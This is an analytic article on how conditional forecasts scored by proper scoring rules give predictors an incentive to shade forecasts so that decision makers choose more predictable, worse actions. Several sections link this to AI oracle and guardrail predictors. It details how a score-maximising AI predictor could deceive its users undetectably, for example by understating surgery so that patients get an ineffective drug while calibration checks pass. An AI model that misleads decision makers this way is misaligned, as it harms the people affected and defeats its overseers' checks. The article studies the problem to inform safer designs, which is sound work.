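# How accuracy-scored predictors can steer decisions toward predictable outcomes

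## How can a forecast decide which action is taken?

A conditional forecast is a probability distribution over outcomes, given that someone takes a particular action. Decision makers collect these forecasts to compare the actions open to them, and many pay or grade the predictor for accuracy, reasonably expecting this to encourage accurate forecasts. Economists and computer scientists have studied this practice since the late 1990s and have found a flaw. The forecasts influence which action the decision maker takes, and only the forecast for that action can be checked. Under some conditions, a predictor can raise its expected score by giving a false forecast for a good action, so that the decision maker takes a different action whose outcome is easier to predict.

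A predictor is any person or system that reports probabilities and receives a score for their accuracy. Writers in different fields also call it an expert, agent, forecaster or oracle, and many call the decision maker the principal. The predictor in this problem has no stake in the decision except through its score. It is also risk-neutral, meaning that it values a gamble at its average payoff.

### Actions, outcomes and a table of forecasts

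Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a company that must invest in either solar or wind energy. Either investment can end in a profit or a loss. The company asks a predictor to fill in a table with the chance of a profit and of a loss for each investment.

| Action | Profit | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind | 2/5 | 3/5 |

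Each row is a complete forecast, so its entries add up to 1. The columns need not add up to 1, because entries in the same column, such as 2/3 and 2/5, are forecasts for different actions. In general, A is a finite set of actions and Ω is a finite set of outcomes, exactly one of which will occur. P is the table the predictor reports, and P(a) is its row for action a. Q is the table the predictor believes, and Q(a) is its row for action a. An honest predictor reports P = Q.

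An ordinary weather forecast is a table with one row. It gives the chance of sun tomorrow, and everyone can check it against the next day's weather. The company's table covers two possible futures, but only one will happen, so only the forecast for that one can be checked.

### How to score a forecast

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and the outcome that occurred into a number, the score. For a forecast p and an outcome ω, the usual notation is S(p, ω). Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat the score as a reward, so that higher is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, use the opposite sign and treat it as a penalty, as does most recent work. The choice makes no difference to the argument. With scores as rewards, the two most familiar rules are:

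- the logarithmic rule, S(p, ω) = ln p(ω), the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the outcome that occurred;
- the quadratic rule, S(p, ω) = 2p(ω) − Σp², where the sum runs over the squared probabilities of all the outcomes.

Suppose a forecaster gives sun a probability of 1/3 and cloud 2/3. If the day is cloudy, the logarithmic score is ln(2/3), about −0.41, and the quadratic score is 4/3 − 5/9, about 0.78. If the day is sunny, the scores drop to about −1.10 and 0.11. The logarithmic score is never above zero, and it falls without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. The quadratic score stays between −1 and 1.

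Before the outcome is known, the predictor can only work with an average. If it believes q and reports p, its expected score is

S(p, q) = Σ q(ω) S(p, ω),

that is, the score for each outcome, weighted by how likely the predictor thinks that outcome is. A scoring rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every belief q and every report p, so that no report has a higher expected score than the honest one. It is strictly proper if every dishonest report does worse. The word "strictly" matters, as Chen and colleagues show with a trivial case: a decision maker who always pays the predictor $5 uses a proper scoring rule, since lying gains nothing, but honesty gains nothing either.

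A scoring rule can seem natural without being proper. For example, the rule S(p, ω) = p(ω) scores a predictor by the probability it gave to the actual outcome. A predictor that believes the chance of profit is 2/3 expects a score of 5/9 if it reports that belief, but 2/3 if it reports that profit is certain. The rule therefore pushes predictors toward overconfidence.

The quadratic rule does not have this defect, and a line of algebra is enough to prove it. Its expected score is

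S(p, q) = 2Σ p(ω)q(ω) − Σ p(ω)² = Σ q(ω)² − Σ (p(ω) − q(ω))².

The predictor's expected score is the sum of its squared beliefs, Σq², minus the sum of squared gaps between report and belief, Σ(p − q)². The report p does not affect the first sum. The second is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the predictor maximizes its expected score only by reporting what it believes. A predictor that believes the chance of profit is 2/3 expects a score of 0.556 if it reports 2/3 and 0.447 if it exaggerates to 9/10.

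Under the logarithmic rule with two outcomes, a predictor that believes the chance of profit is q and reports p has an expected score of q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). The slope of this score as p changes is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive when p is below q, zero at p = q, and negative above it, so the honest report has the highest expected score. With q = 2/3, the honest report has an expected score of −0.637, and the exaggerated report of 9/10 has one of −0.838.

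A predictor that honestly reports its belief q expects a score of S(q, q), called its honest expected score and written G(q). G(q) is Σq² for the quadratic rule and Σ q ln q for the logarithmic rule. In both cases G is convex, as it must be for any proper rule, so it is higher for confident beliefs than for an even mixture of them.

These scoring rules are older than the decision problem. Brier introduced a quadratic score for weather forecasts in 1950, and Waghmare and Ziegel credit him as the first to look for a rule under which forecasters could not improve their scores by misreporting their beliefs. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952, and McCarthy clearly stated the condition of properness in 1956. The forecasting platform Good Judgment Open now rates its users with the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

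Both calculations assume that the belief q stays fixed while the report p varies. This assumption is safe for weather, which will be the same whatever the forecaster reports. It fails when a forecast changes the event it describes, as a published inflation forecast may. It also fails, in a different way, when the forecast helps determine which event happens.

### From the table to an action

A decision rule maps the reported table to an action, or to a probability for each action. Chen and colleagues write R(P, a) for the probability that the decision maker takes action a after seeing the table P. They assume the predictor knows the rule in advance. This assumption is easy to meet in a case like the company's, because a predictor asked about profit can guess that the company will favour the more profitable option.

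The max rule always takes the action whose reported forecast looks best to the decision maker, given their preferences over outcome distributions. The company wants the highest chance of profit, so after seeing the table above, it compares 2/3 with 2/5 and builds solar panels. The max rule seems hard to object to, since the company paid for forecasts in order to make the best choice, and any other action would go against them.

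When the solar investment makes a profit or a loss, the company scores the solar row against that outcome and pays the predictor based on the score. It cannot score the wind row, because it built no turbines. Other firms' wind results cannot be used instead, because the forecast was about this company's investment. In general, a decision maker cannot score the forecasts for rejected actions, because those actions have no outcomes.

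Under the max rule, then, the predictor's expected score depends on one row only. If a* is the action that the company takes after seeing P, the predictor expects

S(P(a*), Q(a*)).

Because a* depends on P, the report affects this expected score in two ways. It supplies the forecast that the company scores, and it determines which belief, Q(a*), the predictor uses to calculate that forecast's expected score. The proof that honesty is best covers only the first effect, because it holds the belief fixed. If the company had settled on a* before asking, this would be the expected score of an ordinary forecast, and the predictor would do best to report Q(a*) honestly.

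When the company builds solar, the forecast for wind does not affect a predictor's score. Two predictors might agree that solar has a 2/3 chance of profit, while one gives wind 2/5 and the other gives it 1/10. Both forecasts lead the company to solar, and both predictors earn the same score whatever happens. Chen and colleagues use this observation to prove that no scoring rule can strictly reward honesty about an action the decision maker will never take. Suppose the decision maker's final choice gives wind no chance, and two predictors' beliefs differ only about wind. Any report then has the same expected score for both, so a report that is best for one is also best for the other, but it cannot be the honest report of both. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) concludes more generally that when someone acts on the forecasts,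 a proper score can depend on the forecasts for untaken actions only through their effect on which action that person takes.

A careless forecast about an action that really is worse may do little harm, since the company would have rejected that action anyway. But if the company builds wind turbines because a predictor understated solar's chances, it misses the better investment and never collects the evidence that would expose the error.

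### Where the problem comes from

The economist Robin Hanson proposed the first widely discussed scheme of this kind. In *My Best Idea* (2026), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he dates the idea to 25 April 1996 and says it combines two older ones: that speculative markets are good at pooling information, and that information is valuable mainly when it bears on a specific decision. His decision markets, which he set out in a 1999 article, would have one market for each action, in which traders forecast what would follow if the decision maker took it. Once the decision was made, the markets for all the other actions would be void. Hanson did not analyse the traders' incentives. In 2010 the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm showed that his design lacks the incentive for accuracy that an ordinary prediction market has, even for the last trader before the decision. Their predictors may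 mislead even though they have no interest in which decision is made, unlike those in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), which care which decision follows from their forecasts.

The question has returned because of proposals to build advanced AI systems that only make predictions. For well over a decade, researchers have discussed AI "oracles", systems that only answer questions, as a way to get useful work from a powerful system without giving it the means to pursue its own goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes such a design, called Scientist AI, notes that the answers would still affect the world because users act on them. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues develop the design's predictor. They want it to forecast the consequences of actions, among other things,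 and to act as a guardrail, with the surrounding software blocking a candidate action if its predicted risk of harm is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the same component as a supervisor for systems that do act. If an AI agent proposed installing a software patch, the predictor would estimate what is likely to follow.

As in the company's choice between solar and wind, a predictor describes what each option would lead to, and what happens next depends on that description. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, warns that an AI system that optimises for predictive accuracy has an incentive to steer its users toward predictable actions. The argument about scores assumes a predictor that maximises its expected score, for whatever reason, and a trained system may or may not do this. Bengio and colleagues design their training process so that a prediction's effects on the world never count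 in the system's favour, and they argue that this removes the motive to steer.

### The argument in three steps

In the company's original table, the predictor has no reason to mislead because solar is both the better investment and the one with the slightly higher honest expected score under the quadratic rule (0.556 against 0.52 for wind). Suppose instead that the predictor believes wind has a 1/10 chance of profit and a 9/10 chance of loss.

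1. An honest predictor expects different scores for different actions. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecast for solar has an expected score of 0.556 and an honest forecast for wind one of 0.82, because a near-certain loss is easier to predict than an uncertain profit.
2. The decision maker takes the action whose forecast looks best and scores only the forecast for that action. The predictor's report therefore settles which of the two expected scores it will get.
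3. A predictor that maximises its expected score gains by making the good but uncertain action look bad. If it reports that solar has a 1/20 chance of profit, the company builds wind turbines, the predictor expects 0.82 for a perfectly truthful forecast about wind, and no outcome ever contradicts what it reported about solar.

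## Why do accuracy scores pay more for predictable outcomes?

The quadratic rule is strictly proper, but an honest forecast for wind still has a higher expected score (0.82) than an honest forecast for solar (0.556). This gap comes from a property that all proper rules share.

### What properness leaves out

Properness guarantees only that, for a fixed distribution, no report has a higher expected score than the honest one. The honest report's expected score is 0.556 for solar and 0.82 for wind. Properness doesn't restrict how these two scores compare, because an ordinary forecaster never gets to choose between them. A weather forecaster on a stormy coast would score better in a desert, but still does best on the coast by being honest.

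Meteorologists run into this gap when they compare forecasters. Weather is easier to forecast in some places and seasons than in others, so Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of situations mix a forecaster's skill with the predictability of the situations. A forecast that determines which action the company takes can also make the outcome easier to predict, which a weather forecast can't do.

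The gap also matters when predictors can influence the outcome directly. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) point out that a prediction market on whether a terrorist attack will happen may reward terrorism, and that a company's internal market on whether a product will launch successfully may reward sabotage. Properness alone does not prevent this, so they work out which proper rules avoid rewarding such acts.

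### The convex function behind every proper rule

When a predictor compares actions, it compares values of G, the honest expected score. McCarthy in 1956 and Savage in 1971 showed that every proper rule for a finite set of outcomes comes from a convex function, and Gneiting and Raftery proved a rigorous and more general version. Apart from technical conditions on infinite scores, a rule is proper if and only if it has the form

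S(p, i) = G(p) − Σ pⱼG′ⱼ(p) + G′ᵢ(p),

where i is the outcome that occurred, the sum runs over all outcomes j, G is convex, and G′ⱼ(p) is the slope of G with respect to the probability of outcome j. The rule is strictly proper if and only if G is strictly convex, meaning that its graph has no straight stretches. The G in this formula is the honest expected score itself.

With two outcomes, the theorem has a simple picture. Let p be the reported chance of success, and draw G as a curve over the interval from 0 to 1. Then draw the tangent to the curve at p. The predictor's score if the action succeeds is the tangent's height at 1, and its score if the action fails is the tangent's height at 0. In symbols,

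S(p, success) = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) and S(p, failure) = G(p) − pG′(p).

Under the quadratic rule, G(p) = p² + (1 − p)². At a report of 0.25, the tangent to G has height 0.625 and slope −1. The predictor scores −0.125 after a success and 0.875 after a failure, which are the tangent's heights at 1 and 0. If the predictor believes the chance of success is q, its expected score is the tangent's height at q. G is convex and never falls below its tangents, so the expected score is at most G(q), which the predictor gets by honestly reporting q.

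*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) briefly explains why G has to be convex. For any fixed report, the expected score is an average of the possible scores weighted by the predictor's beliefs, so it is a straight line when plotted against the belief. Under the quadratic rule, a report of 1/2 always scores 0.5, which gives a flat line, while a report of 1/10 has an expected score of 0.98 − 1.6q, where q is the believed probability, which gives a falling line. The flat line is higher at q = 1/2, and the falling line is higher at q = 1/10, where it reaches 0.82. If honest reporting always gives the highest expected score, G must follow the highest line at each belief, and the upper edge of a family of straight lines is always convex.

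Convexity means that G at a mixture of two beliefs is no higher than the matching average of G at the two beliefs. A 2/3 chance of profit is a mixture of certain profit and certain loss, so G(2/3) can be no higher than 2/3 of G(1) plus 1/3 of G(0). Under the quadratic rule, these values are 0.556 and 1. The difference is what the predictor would gain, on average, from a perfect test of whether solar will be profitable, so convexity gives the predictor a reason to study the question. But the predictor can also expect a score of 1 without learning anything, by forecasting a project that everyone knows will fail.

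### An even chance against a likely failure

For an action that either succeeds or fails, the honest expected scores are as follows.

| Chance of success | G, logarithmic rule | G, quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.25 | −0.562 | 0.625 |
| 0.1 | −0.325 | 0.820 |
| 0.05 | −0.199 | 0.905 |

If failure is certain, the expected score is 0 under the logarithmic rule and 1 under the quadratic rule. G is the same for chances of 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95 as for 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, respectively, because both rules are symmetric between success and failure.

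The first two rows of the table are Othman and Sandholm's 2010 example, which Hudson reworks. A decision maker wants a success and can choose between an action with a 0.5 chance of success and one with a 0.25 chance. Under the logarithmic rule, an honest predictor's expected score is −0.693 for the better action and −0.562 for the worse one, so it would prefer the worse action. Simple accuracy scoring has the same problem. If the predictor scores 1 when the outcome it called most likely occurs and 0 otherwise, its expected score is 0.5 for the better action and 0.75 for the worse one. This rule is proper, though not strictly proper, and its G is the probability of the most likely outcome.

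Under any strictly proper rule that treats success and failure alike, G rises with the distance between the chance of success and 1/2. The predictor therefore expects a higher score from the worse of two actions exactly when their chances of success add up to less than 1. In the company's original table, solar at 2/3 and wind at 2/5 add up to more than 1, so the predictor's interests match the company's. With wind at 1/10, the sum is less than 1 and their interests conflict. If every available action is more likely to fail than to succeed, as with most early drug candidates, the predictor scores best when the decision maker chooses the worst one.

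In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer give a more extreme example, in which the best action makes m possible outcomes equally likely and a bad action always leads to the same bad outcome. Under the quadratic rule, an honest predictor expects a score of 2/m − m(1/m²) = 1/m from the best action and 1 from the bad one. With ten outcomes, it expects ten times as much from the bad action. Under the logarithmic rule, it expects −ln m from the best action and 0 from the bad one, so the gap grows without limit as m increases. The predictor both recommends an action and forecasts its outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that rewarding it for accuracy about details beyond the action's expected value would draw it toward actions that are easy to predict.

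### Predictable categories

When outcomes fall into separate categories, "predictable" has a precise meaning under each rule. Under the logarithmic rule, G is the negative of the Shannon entropy (−Σ q ln q), the standard measure of uncertainty, so a predictable action is one whose outcome distribution has low entropy. Under the quadratic rule, G is Σq², the probability that two independent draws from the distribution agree.

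With only two outcomes, the two measures always rank actions in the same order, but with more outcomes they can disagree. Suppose one action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability, and another leads to four outcomes with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The quadratic values of G are 0.50 and 0.52, so a predictor scored by that rule does slightly better on average when the action with four outcomes is taken. The logarithmic values are −0.693 and −0.940, so a predictor scored by that rule does better on average when the action with two outcomes is taken.

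The decision maker also affects predictability by choosing how finely to divide the outcomes. Suppose solar has a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 1/10 chance. If the company asks for the size of any profit, in four bands that are equally likely given a profit, the honest expected score under the quadratic rule drops from 0.556 to 0.222 for solar but only from 0.82 to 0.813 for wind. The finer categories mainly make solar's outcome harder to predict, because solar is more likely to make a profit, and wind's advantage in expected score more than doubles. If the company instead divides losses into four equally likely bands and leaves profit as one category, solar scores 0.472 and wind scores 0.213. The predictor now prefers solar, although neither investment has changed. Under the logarithmic rule, these changes to the categories shift the predictor's preference in the same directions.

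Under these two rules, splitting a category that has some probability can only lower G, and merging categories can only raise it. A company can remove some accidental differences in predictability by merging outcomes it does not need to distinguish, but not all of them, since the conflict between solar and wind exists even with two categories.

### Predictable numbers

When the outcome is a number, such as next year's profit, people often describe a predictable action as one with low variance. Hudson uses this language for the example with chances of 0.5 and 0.25. It is accurate there, because with two outcomes the quadratic G equals 1 − 2q(1 − q), and q(1 − q) is the variance of an outcome coded as 1 for success and 0 for failure. For numbers in general, whether it is accurate depends on the scoring rule. Three rules are common:

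- Squared error: the predictor reports a single number, and its score is minus the squared distance between that number and the outcome. The best report is the mean of the predictor's belief.
- The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, a standard tool for checking weather forecasts: for every possible threshold, the rule treats "will the outcome be at or below this value?" as a yes-or-no question, applies a quadratic penalty, and adds up the penalties over all thresholds.
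- The logarithmic score: the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome.

Squared error is proper but not strictly proper, because any forecast with the right mean gets the same score. Suppose the predictor's belief is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Gneiting and Raftery show that the expected CRPS of an honest forecast is minus half the average distance between two independent draws, which for a normal distribution is −σ/√π. For the logarithmic score, the penalty formula in Gneiting's lecture slides leads to an expected score of about −ln σ − 1.42.

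| Score | Honest expected score | Gain when σ falls from 10 to 1 | Gain when σ falls from 1 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | −σ² | 99 | 0.99 |
| CRPS | −σ/√π | 5.08 | 0.51 |
| Logarithmic | −ln σ − 1.42 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

All three scores rise as σ falls, so a predictor with normal beliefs always prefers the action with the lower variance. The strength of this preference depends on the score. Under squared error, almost all of the gain comes from avoiding very uncertain actions, whereas under the logarithmic score each tenfold cut in σ adds the same amount.

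Only squared error gives an honest expected score equal to minus the variance for every distribution. When beliefs are not bell-shaped, scoring rules can favour different actions. For example, suppose three actions each have an average profit of zero, measured in millions of dollars. The first has normally distributed profits with σ = 0.5. The second has two clusters, a profit or a loss of about 1 with equal probability, as when a project depends on one court ruling. The third almost always breaks even, but has a 1 in 100 chance of a shock, which is equally likely to be a gain or a loss of 10. In the second and third actions, profit varies around these values with a standard deviation of 0.01.

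| Action | Variance | G, squared error | G, CRPS | G, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, σ = 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.28 | −0.73 |
| Two clusters | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.50 | 2.49 |
| Rare shocks | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.11 | 3.12 |

Under squared error, the predictor's expected score is best for the normal action. Under CRPS, it is best for the action with rare shocks, since two independent draws from that distribution are usually close together. Under the logarithmic score, it is better for either of the other actions than for the normal one, because the predictor can place nearly all its probability on a few narrow ranges. A decision maker who watches only for a bias toward low variance would therefore miss a bias toward the action with rare, large shocks.

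### Why rescaling the score does not help

The decision maker can't remove the preference by multiplying every score by a positive number a and adding a constant b. This turns G into aG + b, so an action with a higher G before the change still has a higher G afterwards. Subtracting 1 from every quadratic score makes solar −0.444 and wind −0.18, which leaves the gap at 0.264. Halving all payments halves the gap, but it also halves the predictor's loss from a dishonest report about the chosen action. Waghmare and Ziegel treat two rules as equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus some function of the outcome, because such changes leave the best report about a fixed distribution the same.

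Adding a different amount to the score for each outcome can change which option has the higher expected score. If the company adds 1 whenever it makes a profit, the rule remains strictly proper, because the report does not affect the size of the bonus. An honest report now has an expected score of 1.222 for solar and 0.92 for wind. Hudson's statement that all strictly proper rules give higher expected scores to more extreme distributions should therefore be limited to rules that treat all outcomes alike. The bonus works only because it rewards the predictor for profit, and to set it the company has to decide how much each outcome is worth.

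The company could also add a different amount for each action. An extra payment of 0.264 whenever it builds solar would make the predictor indifferent between the two investments. But to choose the amount, the company would need to know both values of G, which depend on the beliefs it is paying the predictor to reveal.

Subtracting G(p) from the score would base the adjustment on the predictor's own report, p. An honest predictor would then expect a score of zero from every action, so it would have no preference between them. But under the quadratic rule, a predictor that believes the chance of profit is q and reports p would expect 2(q − p)(2p − 1). With q = 2/3, this is zero for an honest report and 0.028 for a report of 7/12, so the predictor has a reason to understate its confidence.

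No adjustment of this kind can succeed, because of the theorem about convex functions. For a predictor to be indifferent between all possible actions, G would have to be the same for every belief. A constant function is convex but not strictly convex, so the rule could not be strictly proper. Apart from extreme forecasts that rule an outcome out, the rule would be equivalent to the flat payment of $5.

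Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, reach a similar conclusion for numerical outcomes. If an honest predictor's expected score did not depend on σ, the score would have to ignore how concentrated the forecast is, so it would be a poor way to rank forecasts. They propose the weaker condition that a small error, measured relative to σ, should lower the expected score by the same amount whatever σ is. The logarithmic score meets this condition, but CRPS does not. An honest predictor still expects a higher logarithmic score when σ is smaller, because the condition only restricts how much inaccurate reports lower the score.

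Meteorologists have tried to allow for predictability with skill scores, which measure how much a forecast improves on a reference forecast, usually one based on historical averages. The reference forecast gets a skill score of 0 and a perfect forecast gets 1. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying rule is proper, so a forecaster can sometimes expect a better score by misreporting. For the quadratic score, this advantage becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. A rival predictor's forecast for the same action could also serve as the reference, since it is subject to the same uncertainty about the outcome.

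## How would a predictor shade its forecasts, and what would it cost the decision maker?

Suppose a hospital must choose between surgery and a drug for a group of similar patients. The predictor believes surgery works 60% of the time and the drug 5%. The hospital asks the predictor for a success probability for each treatment, gives every patient the treatment with the higher reported probability, and scores that probability by the quadratic rule. If the predictor is honest, the patients have surgery and the predictor expects a score of G(0.6) = 0.52. If the patients took the drug instead, an honest forecast for it would have an expected score of G(0.05) = 0.905.

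### Free lies and costly lies

A predictor that knows the max rule can choose its forecasts to get the treatment it wants. If the hospital is going to give the drug, the best forecast for the drug is the honest 5%, because the quadratic rule is proper. The predictor then only has to make surgery look worse, so it reports that surgery works 4% of the time. The hospital compares 4% with 5%, gives the drug, and scores only the accurate 5% forecast. The surgery forecast is wrong by 56 percentage points, but this doesn't lower the predictor's score.

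The predictor could also leave surgery at 60% and report 61% for the drug. The hospital would again give the drug, but the predictor would be scored on a false forecast. With two outcomes, reporting p when the true chance is q lowers the expected quadratic score by 2(p − q)², which here is 0.627. The predictor would expect a score of 0.278, much less than it would expect from honest forecasts.

The predictor's best response to the max rule is therefore to report the action with the highest G honestly and every other action as slightly worse. This is impossible only when the action with the highest G is certain to fail, because no forecast can be lower than 0%. The predictor can then report 0.1% for that action and 0% for the rest, which lowers its expected score by 0.000002.

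### When shading pays

As with solar and wind, shading pays when the two actions' chances of success add up to less than 1. If the best action succeeds with probability b and a worse one with probability q, the predictor's gain under the quadratic rule from switching the decision maker to the worse one is

G(q) − G(b) = 2(b − q)(1 − b − q).

Only a treatment that works less than 10% of the time can replace one that works 90% of the time, but any worse treatment can replace one that works 50% of the time or less.

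The factor b − q in the formula is also the hospital's loss, measured as a drop in the probability of success. The value of the whole formula can be much larger or smaller than this loss.

| Best action succeeds | Worse action succeeds | Predictor's gain | Successes lost per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 0.385 | 55 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.125 | 25 |
| 90% | 9% | 0.016 | 81 |
| 30% | 29% | 0.008 | 1 |

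The largest loss in the table comes with one of the smallest gains in the predictor's score. A predictor that cares only about its score would still shade its forecast for that gain, but even a slight reluctance to lie or a slight concern for the patients would be enough to stop it.

In Hudson's medical example, some intensive-care patients have a 90% chance of dying with ordinary care and a 20% chance with extra care. Under accuracy scoring, the predictor does best by reporting an honest 90% for ordinary care and something above 90% for extra care, which makes ordinary care look safer. Compared with honest reporting, this raises the predictor's expected score by 0.14 under the quadratic rule, and 70 more patients in every hundred die.

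With more than two actions, G is highest at either the best or the worst one, so the predictor wants one of those two chosen. Adding an option can therefore lead to a worse decision. A hospital choosing between treatments that work 60%, 55% and 50% of the time loses nothing to shading, but if it adds a treatment that works 5% of the time, shading will lead it to give that one.

A decision maker could try to exploit this pattern. If the highest reported figure is 5% and the predictor is playing its best reply, every other treatment must be at least as good, so the hospital should choose any of the others. But a predictor that knew about this new decision rule would shade its forecasts differently.

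The condition also changes if the decision maker pays for improvement instead of accuracy, as decision markets do. Each trader's forecast earns its score minus that of the forecast before it. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager who uses such a market to choose between two software developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance, and a trader believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If the trader reports honestly, the manager hires B and the trader earns nothing, because the market's forecast for B was already 80%. If the trader instead raises the forecast for A to 70% and lowers the forecast for B below that, the manager hires A and the trader is rewarded for correcting the forecast for A. The two developers' chances add up to well over 1, so a predictor paid for accuracy alone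 would have no reason to mislead the manager, but the trader does because the market's forecast for A is wrong.

### Adding a floor

The hospital might find it odd to give a drug with a forecast of 5%, so suppose it refuses any treatment with a forecast below 30% and gives the predictor a score of zero if it gives no treatment. The predictor now has to overstate the drug's chance, so it reports 30% for the drug and 29% for surgery. Its expected score is 0.905 − 2(0.25)² = 0.78, which is less than the 0.905 it could expect without the 30% rule but well above the 0.52 it would get for honest forecasts. The patients therefore still get the drug.

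A higher floor increases the scoring penalty for the lie. In this example, a floor of about 49% is enough to make honesty score better. But the hospital can only choose such a floor safely if it already knows that some treatment works at least half the time. If the best treatment worked 40% of the time, no treatment would meet the floor under honest forecasts.

### What the hospital's records would show

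A common way to check a predictor is a calibration test, which groups its forecasts by the probability it gave and compares each group with what happened. Without a floor, the shading predictor passes this test, because the hospital's records contain only the drug, with a forecast of 5% and a success rate of 5%. These records look exactly like those of an honest predictor in a world where surgery really works 4% of the time, so no statistical test on them can tell the two predictors apart, however many patients the hospital treats.

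The predictor's score doesn't expose the problem either. It averages 0.905, while an honest predictor at another hospital with the same kinds of patients averages 0.52, so an administrator who compared their scores would keep the one whose patients fare worse.

In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij call a set of forecasts observationally correct if it is right about every action that has some chance of being taken once the forecasts are known, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the others. In their example, a forecaster finds traffic on Route A hard to predict and announces a terrible jam there. Every driver takes Route B, which is easier to predict, and nobody finds out that Route A was clear. These forecasts are observationally correct but counterfactually false.

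With the 30% floor, the hospital's records do expose the predictor, because the drug works far less often than forecast. If 20 patients take a drug that works 5% of the time, the hospital should expect one success. If the drug worked 30% of the time, the chance of one success or none would be less than 1 in 100.

When there is no floor, the hospital needs evidence about the treatment it rejected to detect shading. A small trial would be enough here. If five patients had surgery, the chance of at least two successes would be 91% at the true success rate, but only about 1.5% if the 4% forecast were right. A company that can build only one power plant can't run such a trial, and a trial of a dangerous action may be unacceptable.

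A second forecast, from someone with no stake in the same score, could also alert the hospital. If a surgeon who knows the literature puts surgery at 60%, the hospital learns that one of the two forecasts is badly wrong, but not which one, and the predictor has the better record. A second predictor scored the same way would not help much, since it would also expect a higher score if the patients took the drug.

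The hospital could also audit the predictor, for example by reading its working notes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models a forecast that shifts the probability of a single event, with audits whose chance of exposing a lie grows with the squared gap between the report and the truth. A heavier penalty brings the predictor's best report closer to the truth, but exact honesty is never optimal unless the event has an even chance. Such an audit would work better against the lie about surgery, which has to be large to have any effect. But if the treatments worked 30% and 29% of the time, a lie of little more than one point would be enough, and the chance of exposure would be about 1 in 10,000. Chan also notes that the model assumes an auditor who can tell how far the report is from the truth, and that it is unclear how to penalize an algorithm.

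### When the decision maker follows forecasts only partly

Many decision makers lean towards the action with the better forecast without always taking it. A common model of this is the softmax rule, which for two treatments gives surgery with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−k(s − d))),

where s and d are the reported success probabilities of surgery and the drug. The number k sets how strongly the hospital responds to the forecasts. When k is 10, every 10-point difference between them multiplies the odds in favour of the better-looking treatment by about 2.7.

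Under this rule, some patients always get each treatment, so a false forecast about surgery now lowers the predictor's expected accuracy. The loss is tiny for small errors because the penalty is quadratic. Suppose k is 2 and the predictor understates surgery by one point. It loses about 0.00015 in expected accuracy, but it also moves about 0.4% of patients from surgery to the drug, which gains it about 0.0014. Some shading therefore benefits the predictor whenever the two values of G differ.

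The table gives the predictor's best reports under each rule, which I calculated numerically for the two softmax cases.

| Rule | Best report for surgery | Best report for the drug | Patients given surgery | Success rate, honest reports | Success rate, shaded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max rule | below 5% | 5% | 0% | 60% | 5% |
| Softmax, k = 10 | 0% | 25% | 8% | 60% | 9% |
| Softmax, k = 2 | 54% | 17% | 68% | 46% | 42% |

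When the hospital responds strongly, the outcome is almost as bad as under the max rule, although both errors now appear in its records. When it responds weakly, shading reduces successes by only 4 per hundred patients, but the weak response itself reduces them by 14 even if the predictor is honest, because a quarter of the patients get the drug.

The softmax rule distorts forecasts even when the treatment that works better is also the easier one to predict. If the treatments work 90% and 40% of the time, a predictor facing the max rule gains nothing by misreporting those rates. Under softmax, it overstates the 90% rate and understates the 40% one, because its score improves when more patients get the better treatment.

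Hudson points out that these errors reinforce one another when a predictor learns by trial. Once its forecast for surgery is badly wrong, it scores poorly whenever a patient has surgery, so it has more reason to keep patients away from surgery. It also has less reason to correct the forecast, because a better one would send more patients to surgery.

The predictor's error is limited when the event's probability changes only gradually with the forecast. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies a single forecast that changes the probability of the event it describes. It shows that, under the quadratic rule, the gap between the best-scoring report and the event's probability given that report is at most the steepness of the response multiplied by the report's distance from 50%. This limit gives no protection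 at a tie under the max rule, because the decision jumps from one action to another there.

### More than two outcomes

A treatment that works 90% of the time is fairly safe from shading when the forecast covers only success and failure, but it can become vulnerable when the outcome categories are finer. Suppose surgery has this success rate, and the hospital also asks for the week of recovery, which is equally likely to be any of nine weeks. G for surgery falls from 0.82 to 0.10, while G is 0.52 for a drug that works 40% of the time and always in the first week. The predictor now gains by making surgery look worse than the drug.

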